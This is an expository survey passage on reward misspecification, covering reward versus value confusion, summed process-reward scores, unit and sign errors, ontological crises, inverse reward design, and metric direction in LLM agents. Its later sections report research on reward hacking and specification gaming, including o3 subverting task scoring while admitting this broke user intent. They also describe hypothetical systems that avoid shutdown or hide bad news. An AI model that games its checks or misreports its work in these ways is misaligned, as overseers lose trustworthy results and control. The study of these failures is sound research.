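Comparisons between clips of equal length can't detect a constant added to every step's reward, because it adds the same amount to both clips. A learned advantage function may therefore come out too high or too low. Knox and colleagues showed that when this function is used as reward, the effect on the agent depends on the loop with the highest total reward. If that total is positive, the agent never finishes, and if it is negative, the agent heads for an ending even in tasks where it should carry on.

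Knox and colleagues tested this rule in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, each comparing an agent that accumulated the learned scores with one that just took the highest-scoring action, which is the right way to use an advantage. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs, and the rule predicted which would do better in 73 of them. The preferences were simulated, and the researchers had arrived at the rule by studying grid worlds of the same kind.

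A partial remedy is to include clips that run past the end of an episode and set the reward after the end to zero. This gives the scores a reference point and moves the best score in each situation closer to zero, though not all the way.

The problem mostly doesn't affect chat models. Developers usually treat a whole reply as one action and train on its reward model score without adding the scores of later replies, so the highest-scoring reply is the same whether the score is a reward or an advantage. Knox and colleagues argue that the advantage reading makes better sense of this practice, because an advantage already includes a reply's expected effect on later turns. If the score were a reward, ignoring those turns would need some justification.

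### Credit for getting close

Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may prefer the taste, or may dislike vegetables and eat them to stay healthy. An assistant that can't tell which reason applies might keep cooking vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use this example to introduce the problem of confusing reward with value, and show that even slight confusion can ruin an agent's behaviour.

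The example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives a reward of 0 per step, and each attempt to leave has a small probability $\epsilon$ of taking it to the instrumental goal, a stepping stone where the reward is $-1$ per step. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the common state. The agent should always move on, because this maximizes its average reward per step.

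Suppose $M$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. A faulty reward function is correct everywhere except at the stepping stone, where it gives $M/20$, or 5, instead of −1.

| Behaviour | True average reward per step | Average under the faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay at the stepping stone | −1 | 5 |

The agent stays at the stepping stone, which is the worst it could possibly do. The terminal goal still pays 20 times as much per visit, but each visit sends the agent back for a wait of about 100 steps. Any payment $c$ at the stepping stone traps the agent if

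$$c > \frac{\epsilon M}{1+\epsilon}$$

With these numbers, a payment of 1 is enough.

Marklund and colleagues say that a function $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if, apart from its scale and a constant, it is a weighted average of the two:

$$\hat r = (1-w)\,r + w\,V^*$$

The stepping stone has a low reward but almost the same value as the terminal goal, which is one step away. So in this example, a weight $w$ of about 2% on value is enough to trap the agent. However small the weight, the agent provably ends up at the stepping stone if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

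Ordinary reward learning can produce a value function in place of a reward function. Suppose people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends, but the training formula counts only the rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant, if there are unlimited comparisons between single steps from the same state and these comparisons link all the states. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

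This result differs from Knox and colleagues' finding that an exact advantage is harmless, even though both papers predict the same preference between two clips that start in the same state when nothing is random. The results differ because Marklund and colleagues' reward model scores states, while an advantage function scores actions. Their model therefore keeps rewarding the agent for as long as it stands near the goal. With an advantage function, staying at the stepping stone in the example scores −1.97, so an agent that accumulated exact advantages would leave at once.

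Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment vulnerable:

- Some states offer a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a more general one to future work. They also say their definition is probably too strict for real reward models, which are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. They still expect people's anticipation of future reward to influence these models heavily.

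The clearest real cases come from Atari games in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, which Marklund and colleagues discuss. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, but an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right under a suspect's window without jumping up to make the arrest. Both cases fit the pattern because an agent can stay near the goal indefinitely but can reach it only once.

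Marklund and colleagues also describe two hypothetical cases. An AI therapist treating compulsive hand-washing might learn that it is good when a patient holds off for a minute, then keep asking for one-minute pauses and never longer ones, since a cured patient would stop coming. In the other case, people want a system to shut down, and its reward model rewards steps toward shutdown. The system could earn more reward by staying on and repeating those steps. It would do so because its reward model treated progress toward shutdown as the goal, whereas the usual worry is that a system will avoid shutdown because it needs to be running to pursue its goals.

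### How much harm it does

The practical damage is arguably limited. In Knox and colleagues' grid worlds, misusing advantage as reward made no difference in 93% of runs. Chat models usually receive one score per reply, so they have little reward to accumulate. Rewarding an agent for intermediate steps often helps it learn. An agent that stands on a ladder all day is also easy to spot, and its developers can change the reward.

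Marklund and colleagues respond to the last point that the agent may then find another stepping stone, which would need its own fix. Direct evidence of harm also comes from language models scored on each step of their work. A process reward model scores every step of a solution, typically for correctness, so its scores are messages in the sense used above. Reinforcement learning normally adds these scores up, which treats them as quantities.

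*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found that training collapsed almost from the start when the reward was the sum of a process reward model's scores for each step. The reward model gave planning steps high scores, so the model being trained learned to plan without solving the problem. The researchers replaced the sum with the lowest score among the remaining steps. If three planning steps score 0.9 each and a faulty calculation scores −0.5, the sum is 2.2 and the minimum is −0.5. Another planning step would raise the sum but not the minimum. With this change, the model performed as well as one trained by checking final answers, in about 30% as many training steps.

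Averaging step scores can also cause problems. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the average step score and 60% to the verdict on the whole solution. Both the number of steps and the reward rose throughout training. Another method divided the step rewards by the number of steps, which led the model to write one-step solutions.

The most recent evidence supports both sides. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. Some versions received a score only for the finished edit, while others also received a score for each turn from a language-model judge. The turn scores first encouraged useful habits, such as looking at the footage. But when the weight on these scores stayed fixed, they kept rising while the agent finished fewer tasks, produced worse edits, reasoned at length and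 made redundant tool calls. The training compared each turn with the same turn in other attempts at the task, so the agent wasn't adding up praise as the dog did. It was still learning to do what the judge liked at each turn at the expense of the finished edit.

Zhao and colleagues then reduced the weight of the turn scores to zero between the 20th and 30th of 50 training updates. The agent kept most of the early benefit and reached an overall score of 0.447, compared with 0.413 for training on finished edits alone and 0.284 before any training. Most of the gain came from the longest tasks, where a single score at the end gives little guidance about the earlier steps.

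## What the words of an objective refer to, and whether capability settles it

An optimizer can get the direction of its objective right and still misinterpret the terms. When the objective is to minimize something, it may reduce the wrong thing because it has the unit wrong, measures the right concept badly, or relies on a concept that no longer fits what it has learned about the world.

### A number in the wrong unit

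In September 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, as it arrived at Mars. During the nine-month flight its thrusters fired from time to time to take momentum out of its flywheels, and each firing changed its course slightly. A ground program recorded these pushes in pound-seconds. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the documentation required newton-seconds, and the people modelling the trajectory assumed the data used those units. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so they underestimated every push by that factor. The firings also came 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, because the solar array was lopsided. The navigators meant the orbiter to pass 226 km above the surface, but later estimates put it at 57 km, below the 80 km minimum it needed to survive.

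Before the loss, position estimates that used only Doppler data kept placing the path closer to the planet than other estimates did, and nobody resolved the difference. In a later safety message, NASA (2009) blamed the loss on a verification process that never confirmed that the software met its requirements.

Everyone read the mission's objective correctly, as 226 km, and the faulty number was a measurement they used to steer. A wrong unit in an objective can be harmless, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. It does damage when it affects only one term of a sum. The call centre adds its wage bill to the percentage of callers lost and wants the lowest total, so it should prefer the well-staffed rota (9 + 5 = 14) to the thin one (2 + 20 = 22). If the software stores the percentages as fractions, the totals become 9.05 and 2.2, and the tool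 picks the thin rota, just as it did when the term for callers had the wrong sign. A wrong unit can also defeat a target, since a tool told to keep the rate "under 5" will accept any rota if it stores 60% as 0.6.

### The wrong measure of the right concept

"Congestion" can mean that journeys take a long time or that cars move slowly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call it an ontological misspecification when the reward an agent receives and the reward its designers care about measure the same concept differently.

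In one simulation, an agent controlled cars joining a highway. The true reward depended on short commutes, but the agent's reward used the cars' average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute.

A made-up example shows how average speed can be higher when one car never finishes its journey. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second. If it stays put, nine travel at 25 and one at 0, so the stationary car lowers the average only from 25 to 22.5.

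Designers who write "speed" when they care about commutes have misspecified the objective. If they write "reduce congestion" and a language model takes this to mean speed, the model has misread the objective, or at least guessed badly, though drivers end up stuck on the ramp in both cases.

Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards, four of them ontological, and found that the true reward fell in five cases, three of them ontological. In the other ontological case, a game rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true measure was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so pursuing the wrong measure also raised the score.

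The larger traffic networks did worse because they were better at finding high-scoring behaviour. They had no way to learn what congestion means to a commuter, so the extra capacity could only improve their search.

### Concepts that stop fitting

A call-centre tool told to reduce abandonment might start with a model in which every call is either answered or abandoned. Better data might then show that some of the "abandoned" callers gave up for good, some rang back two minutes later and got through, and some were automated diallers. The manager never distinguished these groups, so the word "abandonment" doesn't settle which of them the tool should try to reduce.

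De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this sort of problem an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world. If the agent replaces its model, a goal defined in terms of the old one may no longer be well defined. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal now means.

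De Blanc's proposal is to translate each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, then score the new state by the average of the old scores:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

A good translation $\phi$, paired with a second translation in the other direction, should let each model reproduce the other's predictions about the effects of actions and about what the agent will see. In the example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It wants to be at the right end, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best translation that de Blanc's program found matched the ends to the ends, the second square to the old second and the fourth to the old third, and split the middle square about evenly between the old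 second and third. The agent should therefore still go to the right end, as most people would expect.

If the agent had wanted the third of the four squares, the same translation would score the fourth of the five at 1 and the middle one at about 0.5. That is reasonable, but someone who cared about being two steps from the left wall would call it wrong. The structure of the two models doesn't show which feature of the old square mattered. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it is too slow for large models.

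An agent could avoid the crisis by pursuing a goal that changes to its model wouldn't affect, such as a signal from its own sensors. De Blanc rejected this option because people who build agents care about the world, and a signal is only a proxy for it.

Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), describes the same difficulty when one agent tries to serve another. People care about things they infer but never observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy or only looks it. These are latent variables in a person's model of the world. A person chooses actions based on their own estimates of these variables, but wants the world to actually be good, not just to be estimated as good. An assistant that optimizes the estimates may learn to hide bad news, because people rank a world higher if they never hear about its atrocities.

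The assistant can't always optimize the thing a person's words refer to, because that thing may not exist. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. If the assistant uses that person's model, it will make poor predictions, but if it uses its own better model, "ghost" refers to nothing. Many concepts should carry over more easily. "Tree" refers to a pattern that is useful for prediction, since an observer can learn about other trees by looking at one, and Wentworth thinks that even an alien could recognize it. It is hard to tell which of a person's concepts have a counterpart in the assistant's model, and what that counterpart is.

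### Treating the stated objective as evidence

An optimizer can guard against referent errors by treating its objective as evidence of what the author wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) formalises this idea. Its central assumption is that authors tend to write objectives that produce good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. An objective therefore gives little evidence of what its author would want in situations the author never considered.

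Suppose an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps with dirt and grass, then sends it somewhere with lava. Nothing in her objective penalizes lava, so a robot that optimizes the objective as written will drive straight through it.

Let $\phi(\xi)$ list the features of a route $\xi$, such as the number of grass squares it crosses, and let the reward be $w \cdot \phi(\xi)$, where $w$ gives each feature a weight. Alice's true weights are $w^*$, but she writes down $\tilde w$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the routes that $\tilde w$ produces on her test maps. The probability that she would write $\tilde w$ is

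$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto e^{\beta\, w^* \cdot\, \tilde\phi}$$

As in the models of human choice described earlier, $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses well. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about what she wants:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot\, \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

$Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every objective Alice could have written. A candidate $w$ gains probability only if her objective led to better behaviour, as measured by $w$, than the alternatives would have.

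No test map contains lava, so every route crosses zero squares of it. In both the numerator and $Z(w)$, the weight on lava is multiplied by zero. If the robot's initial beliefs about lava are independent of its beliefs about other terrain, Alice's objective doesn't change its beliefs about lava, even if she wrote a zero next to "lava".

A robot that knows this may still enter lava. Suppose it thinks that the weight on lava is equally likely to be −2, 0 or +2, and that crossing one square of lava would save it 0.4 points of travel. The average weight is zero, so a robot that maximizes expected reward still crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the detour, because −2 is much worse than losing 0.4 points. In their simulations, this cautious robot entered lava less often than a literal one, even when it had no sensor for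 lava and saw only unfamiliar readings. Both robots did worse when a classifier sorted the terrain first. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot had to infer Alice's objective from terrain that was already classified, which made it harder to identify what it should be unsure about.

The same caution makes the robot avoid a pot of gold that Alice forgot to mention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would eventually have to ask their designers follow-up questions. They also warned that the method can't work well unless something close to the true objective is among the candidates. This limits the method in an ontological crisis, where the robot may lack a term for what the designer cares about.

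Inverse reward design would not catch a reversed sign, either. If Alice accidentally wrote $-w^*$ and never looked at the results, the robot would assume she wanted its terrible behaviour on the test maps and become more confident in the reversed objective. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, keeps the assumption that the stated reward leads to roughly optimal behaviour in the environment its designer had in mind. The method can fill in what a designer left out only if the designer got the tested part approximately right.

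Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their method to the way people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red will usually conclude that not all are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Language models now make inferences like this routinely, which raises the question of whether errors about what an objective's words refer to will disappear as models improve.

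### The argument from capability

The argument that they will disappear can be set out in four premises:

1. Working out what people mean is a capability, like recognizing a face.
2. This capability improves along with the others, and early enough to prevent serious harm.
3. The words of an objective and their context are enough to settle what its author meant.
4. A system that knows what its author meant will pursue it.

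The first premise has the most support. People can't write down exact rules for recognizing a face or flying a helicopter, yet machines have learned to do both. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel asks why human preferences should be different.

Greater capability may make it harder to settle what an author meant. The question of whether automated diallers count as callers arose for the call-centre tool only because it had better data. De Blanc's agent has a crisis because its model of the world has improved. A capable system should be better at noticing such gaps, and it can ask the author about them, but the author may have no answer ready.

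Most of the dispute is over whether a system that understands its author will do what the author meant. Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* argued that a system can't be both brilliant and absurdly literal. He was responding to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, instructed to maximize human happiness, puts everyone on a dopamine drip against their will. He argued that such a machine would know that its reasoning is fallible, that its concepts are imprecise and that its programmers regard the plan as a mistake. To go ahead, it would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond question, a rule Loosemore called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thought that a machine with such a basic contradiction in its design would have made similar blunders throughout its development and never become superintelligent.

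A reader replied in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* that the machine need not be sure of anything. It could understand the protests and agree that its programmers regretted the goal, but it would carry on because nobody had built it to do what they wanted.

The reply is right about the logic. A machine that doubts its own reasoning has cause to check whether the drip produces what its code defines as happiness. If it does, the check will confirm that. The programmers' horror counts against the plan only if the goal refers in some way to what they want.

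Loosemore's answer to this was to give the machine checking code that compares its plans with its programmers' intentions and can always overrule the machine. Yudkowsky had objected that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to consult people before acting would rewire them before asking. Both points are fair, because Loosemore was describing a rule to get permission before acting, which blocks the rewiring, and Yudkowsky was describing a score for approval, which rewards it. A designer who relies on a check therefore has to make sure the machine takes "approval" to mean permission.

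Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument by pointing out that people write the first version of a system's goal before the system is clever enough to help them. If that version is slightly wrong, the system may later understand the error perfectly and still act on that goal. Telling it to adopt better values once it understands them doesn't help, because that instruction also has to be written in code at the start.

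Bensinger's argument depends on AI systems coming to understand what people mean only late in their development, but language models did so early. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore consider alignment less difficult than they had before. They had often described two problems, specifying a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones and getting an AI to care about that function. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates the first. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and a device that grants wishes can satisfy this without keeping her alive. Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to solving this problem about as well as an ordinary person could, since it usually did what people intended and gave sensible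 answers to moral questions. People could also question it and read its answers, which makes its understanding more useful than one they couldn't access.

According to Barnett, MIRI answered that the argument was always about whether an AI would care about human values, not whether it would understand them. He quotes Nate Soares, who wrote that most of the problem is "about pointing powerful cognition at anything at all". Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might not care about human values, but he disputes MIRI's account of the original argument, because its writings had also presented the specification problem as hard. He also quotes Bensinger's admission that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early.

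The evidence favours Barnett on timing, since a manager can now ask a model what "abandonment" means before giving it control of the rota. But a function that judges ordinary outcomes well isn't necessarily safe to maximize. A language model whose verdicts are used as an objective becomes a reward model, and a powerful search will look for unusual options that it overrates, just as training on a correctly signed sentiment score turned every story into a wedding. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand judgment better than a human's here. That seems fair for a system that handles everyday requests, but less so for one that searches hard for the highest possible score.

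MIRI's view is often summarized as "The genie knows, but doesn't care", which can describe two different failures. In misspecification, the failure Bensinger described, the system faithfully pursues the objective in its code, but that objective is not what its designers meant. In disobedience, the designers correctly state what they want and the system does something else. Neither failure is a misreading, so misreading could become rare without systems becoming any more likely to do what people want.

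### Models that know what the user wanted

Ignorance can explain why a simple game-playing agent circles a racecourse collecting points instead of finishing, since it has no concept of a race. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case that ignorance doesn't explain. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, gave OpenAI's o3 tasks in programming and AI research, and the model sometimes got high scores by subverting the scoring instead of doing the work. When METR asked o3 whether one such plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

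In a separate test, METR took a task on which o3 often behaved this way and added instructions to solve it as intended or not to cheat. Over 20 runs with each prompt, the instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still behaved this way in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. If o3 had misunderstood the task, a plain correction should have helped.

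An answer given afterwards doesn't prove that o3 was considering the user's wishes while it worked. It may also have treated the tests as a game in which clever shortcuts were fair. On some other tasks, it consistently judged that its shortcut was what the user wanted, so it may have misread the objective there. The behaviour occurred in only 0.7% of runs on METR's broader set of tasks, although METR thinks it may have missed some cases. Still, the ten answers show that a model can recognize what a user wants after doing something else in the same piece of work.

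METR also paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them. Both groups seem to have understood the tasks, so it is hard to explain the difference by a failure of understanding.

More recent results suggest that greater capability can make the problem worse. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings, including customer service, sales and programming, in which a model could score well by doing something its users and developers didn't intend. Every leading model they tested did this at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest rate, and two Claude models had the lowest.

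They then compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning. The second model gamed its task more often in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training had involved code. Part of the increase reflects skill, because the first models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a task to game it. The second models also mentioned a task's relevant weaknesses more often, but the researchers could not tell whether the models had thought about these weaknesses more or only written more down.

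More reasoning did not reliably help either. All six models with adjustable reasoning gamed their tasks more often with high reasoning than with low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model improved in at least one setting. The two Claude models did as badly or worse with no reasoning. If misunderstanding were the main cause, more reasoning should usually have lowered the rate.

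Explicit instructions worked better than they had for METR. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to exploit a particular feature of the task, the models did so much less often, though they didn't stop entirely. The models and tasks differed from METR's, but the wording may have mattered too. "Do not cheat" leaves the model to decide what counts as cheating, which a ban on one specific action avoids. Some of the behaviour may therefore have come from misjudging what the user would accept, but the exploitation that continued despite a specific ban clearly did not.

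Knowing what people mean therefore does not always lead a system to do it, at least for models trained as these were. Whether better training could change this is still an open question. METR thought that more training on following instructions, in more varied settings, might be enough to stop models from gaming tasks that a program scores. It also warned against simply penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, because the model might learn subtler tricks and stop describing them. Developers would then lose some of their best evidence, such as o3's admission, when asked, that its plan was not what the user wanted.

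## Language-model agents given a metric as an instruction

Even a language model that reliably follows its user's intent must first work out what that intent is. If a manager types only "the metric is abandonment, now 12%", the model has to infer whether abandonment should go up or down.

Systems that use language models to search for better programs, prompts or schedules usually need the metric's direction in two places. A language model, the proposer, suggests changes based on the text it is given about the metric. A program, the selector, then compares scores and keeps the better result. The selector works from numbers rather than that text, so either component can have the direction wrong while the other has it right.

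Suppose the proposer suggests ten changes, each of which would move the abandonment rate by one point, eight of them in the direction the proposer was aiming for. The selector undoes every change it scores as worse.

| Proposer tries to | Selector keeps | Abandonment after ten changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the rate | Lower rates | Falls by 8 points |
| Raise the rate | Lower rates | Falls by 2 points |
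| Lower the rate | Higher rates | Rises by 2 points |
| Raise the rate | Higher rates | Rises by 8 points |

The selector decides which way the rate moves, and the proposer affects only how fast. If the proposer misreads the metric's direction, the search still makes slow progress, so the proposer just looks weak. The same mistake in the selector does more harm, because it then keeps exactly the changes that moved the rate the wrong way.

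### A direction for every result

AIDE is an agent that builds machine-learning models by writing programs, running them and revising the best ones. *MLE-World* (2026) describes it as the base of most later agents of this kind and the reference agent for MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions.

AIDE first has a language model draft a few programs. Each program trains a model and prints its score on data held back from training. A language model then reads the printed output and reports whether the run failed and what the score was. AIDE either repairs a failed program or makes one change to the best working one. At the end, it submits the program with the best score.

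AIDE needs a direction for its metric to select the best solution. The algorithm in the original paper, *AIDE* (2025), always returns the solution with the highest evaluation score. In the code, the reviewing model sets the direction. After each run, it fills in a form with four fields: whether there was a bug, a short summary, the value of the metric, and "lower_is_better". According to the form, the last field should be true for measures such as mean squared error and false for measures such as accuracy.

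The reviewing model also receives the task description and the program, so it can infer the direction from much more than the metric's name. But it isn't given its earlier answers and has to determine the direction again after every run. If it had a 0.5% chance of getting the direction wrong each time, and its errors were independent, a search with 100 runs would have a 39% chance of containing at least one wrong entry.

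One wrong entry should do limited damage, because AIDE's comparison code checks that two results have the same direction before it ranks them. An inconsistent entry stops the program with an error, which wastes the run but doesn't select a bad solution. Without this check, the outcome would depend on the order of the results. In the made-up example below, the metric is an error rate, and the program compares each new result with the best so far, using the direction recorded for the new one.

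| Run | Error rate | Recorded direction | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | Lower is better | Run 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | Lower is better | Run 2 |
| 3 | 0.30 | Higher is better (wrong) | Run 3 |
| 4 | 0.18 | Lower is better | Run 4 |

Run 2 was the best, but the wrong entry for run 3 displaced it, so run 4 had to beat only run 3. If the wrong entry had belonged to an excellent result, such as an error rate of 0.10, the program would have discarded that result.

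The check fails if every entry is wrong in the same way. AIDE would then submit the program with the highest error rate and start each improvement from the worst program so far. Independent mistakes are very unlikely to cause this, but a confusing printout could. For example, scikit-learn can report mean squared error as a negative number so that higher is better. If a program prints "validation MSE: −4.2", a reviewing model may mark the metric as "lower is better" because errors should normally be low. AIDE would then rank a score of −9.0 above −4.2, even though it represents a larger error.

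The reviewing model can also record the right number in a form the code rejects. AIDE's code accepts a metric only if it is stored as a decimal. If a program reaches perfect accuracy and the reviewing model enters "1" instead of "1.0", the code treats the score as missing and counts the run as a failure.

One remedy is to take the score from a more reliable source. *MLE-Dojo* (2025), a set of environments for such agents, modified AIDE to select programs by the environment's score instead of the model's validation result. The environment can supply the raw competition score or one based on how the solution ranks against human competitors. With a raw score, the agent still has to know whether higher or lower is better, since this varies by competition, but a ranking score can be defined so that higher is always better.

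### Guessing from the name or fixing a convention

Software had to infer whether to maximize or minimize a metric long before language models did. Keras, a library for training neural networks, can save the network whenever a chosen metric improves. The user can set the direction to "min" or "max", or leave it on "auto". In Keras 2, the documented rule for "auto" was to maximize any metric whose name contained "acc" (for accuracy) or began with "fmeasure", and to minimize all others.

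This rule works for accuracy and for losses, but it minimizes many measures that should be maximized, such as recall, precision and AUC (a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups), because their names don't match the pattern. A user who asked Keras to keep only the best network by recall, and left the setting on "auto", would have kept the one with the lowest recall. The rule would also have maximized a custom measure named "inaccuracy", because the name contains "acc".

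Early stopping in Keras 3 handles this better. It looks for a direction stored with the metric and, if it finds none, raises an error asking the user to choose one. A language model would be much better than the old rule at guessing that recall should be high, but it may guess even when it has no good basis for doing so.

Other systems always treat higher scores as better, so the direction of the metric doesn't have to be guessed. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs with language models, maximizes every measure that the user's evaluation code returns. GEPA, which has a language model rewrite the prompts of another model, follows the same convention. A manager who wants fewer abandoned calls would have to use the negative of the abandonment rate, or the share of callers who get through, as the score.

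If higher scores always count as better, the risk of getting the direction wrong moves to whoever writes the scoring code, which may itself be a language model. If that code returns 12 for an abandonment rate of 12%, the selector will favour higher abandonment in every round. But the mistake can only be in the scoring code, and the direction can't change halfway through a search. GEPA also gives the rewriting model feedback in words. If that feedback treats hang-ups as failures while the score rises with them, the model may keep proposing sensible prompts that the selector rejects.

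A convention doesn't help if the data behind the score are reversed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model, the optimizer, rewrote the instructions that another used to check contracts. Human reviewers had marked whether each clause broke a rule, but the software that loaded their decisions flipped some of them. A higher score still meant closer agreement with the recorded decisions, so the optimizer deleted correct compliance rules to match the flipped decisions.

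### Objectives that language models write themselves

Agents may also have to turn a verbal description into a formal objective. A planner might ask for the cheapest rota that loses no more than 5% of callers. The agent writes this request as equations, then writes code that passes them to a solver, a program that finds the best solution. The code also sets the objective sense, which determines whether the solver minimizes or maximizes.

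Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, drew up a list of 83 ways in which this translation can go wrong. Of these, 18 concern the objective, 18 the variables, 31 the constraints and 16 the implementation in code. Three of them are reversals:

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong optimization direction | A power company wants to minimize its purchasing cost, but the equations maximize it. | The solver buys from expensive generators first. |
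| Wrong sign on one term | A warehouse should pay a penalty for shortages, but the term has a minus sign in a cost that the solver minimizes. | The solver seeks shortages. |
| Wrong objective sense in code | The equations correctly minimize transport cost, but the code tells the solver to maximize. | The solver picks expensive routes. |

The list also includes referent errors. A company delivering chilled goods might want to shorten its longest route so that no load spends too long on the road. A model that minimizes total distance instead has the right direction but the wrong quantity, and it may make the longest route longer.

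Programmers often maximize a profit by minimizing its negative, so a minus sign in the code may be a correct conversion or a mistake. To tell which, someone checking the code has to follow the signs all the way through.

Li and colleagues gave 484 problems to 13 language models to see how often models make these errors. Experts compared each description with the model's equations and code. Of the 6,292 formulations, 92 (1.5%) had objective errors, 1,126 (17.9%) had variable errors, 571 (9.1%) had constraint errors and 675 (10.7%) had implementation errors.

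The 92 objective errors include omitted costs, wrong quantities and wrong units. They exclude cases where the equations were correct but the code had the wrong objective sense, which the experts counted as implementation errors. Because the experts labelled errors only by family, the numbers give only an upper limit on reversals. Each model in this table attempted all 484 problems.

| Model | Objective errors | Implementation errors | Wrong despite the right optimal value |
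|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0 | 0 | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2 | 0 | 5.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 | 6 | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-32b | 4 | 59 | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4b | 13 | 397 | 14.5% |
| ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B | 35 | 11 | 31.1% |

A few weaker models made many of the errors. ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, a small model trained specifically for optimization problems, made more than a third of the objective errors. Qwen3-4b made more than half of the implementation errors. Qwen3.5-Plus made neither type of error in 484 attempts, so it committed none of the three reversals.

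The last column concerns the usual way of grading these systems, running the code and comparing the optimal value with the correct one. Of the 354 ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B formulations that passed this test, 110 were still wrong. For example, a formulation may allow 2.4 truck trips where the number should be whole, but still give the right value because the best answer happens to be a whole number.

Reversals probably account for few of these hidden errors, because reversing an objective usually changes the optimal value. If the cheapest acceptable rota costs 9 and the most expensive costs 20, the reversed program reports 20 and fails the test. It could pass if every acceptable rota cost the same, or if another error hid the change. The test therefore catches reversals better than many other mistakes, but only when somebody already knows the right value, which a manager with a new scheduling problem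 doesn't.

### A detector for these errors

Li and colleagues also built a detector, OptArgus, that needs no reference answer. It consists of several copies of a language model with different instructions. One copy selects the parts of a formulation that need attention and sends them to other copies that specialize in objectives, variables, constraints or code. The system then combines their findings into a short report. The researchers compared it with a single prompt for the whole task, using DeepSeek-V3.2 for both.

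| Test | Single prompt | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct formulations with no false alarm | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| Planted errors where the first finding named the right family | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Planted errors where the first finding named the exact type | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| F1 for any error in model-written formulations | 0.521 | 0.617 |
| F1 for objective errors | 0.404 | 0.541 |
| F1 for implementation errors | 0.294 | 0.431 |

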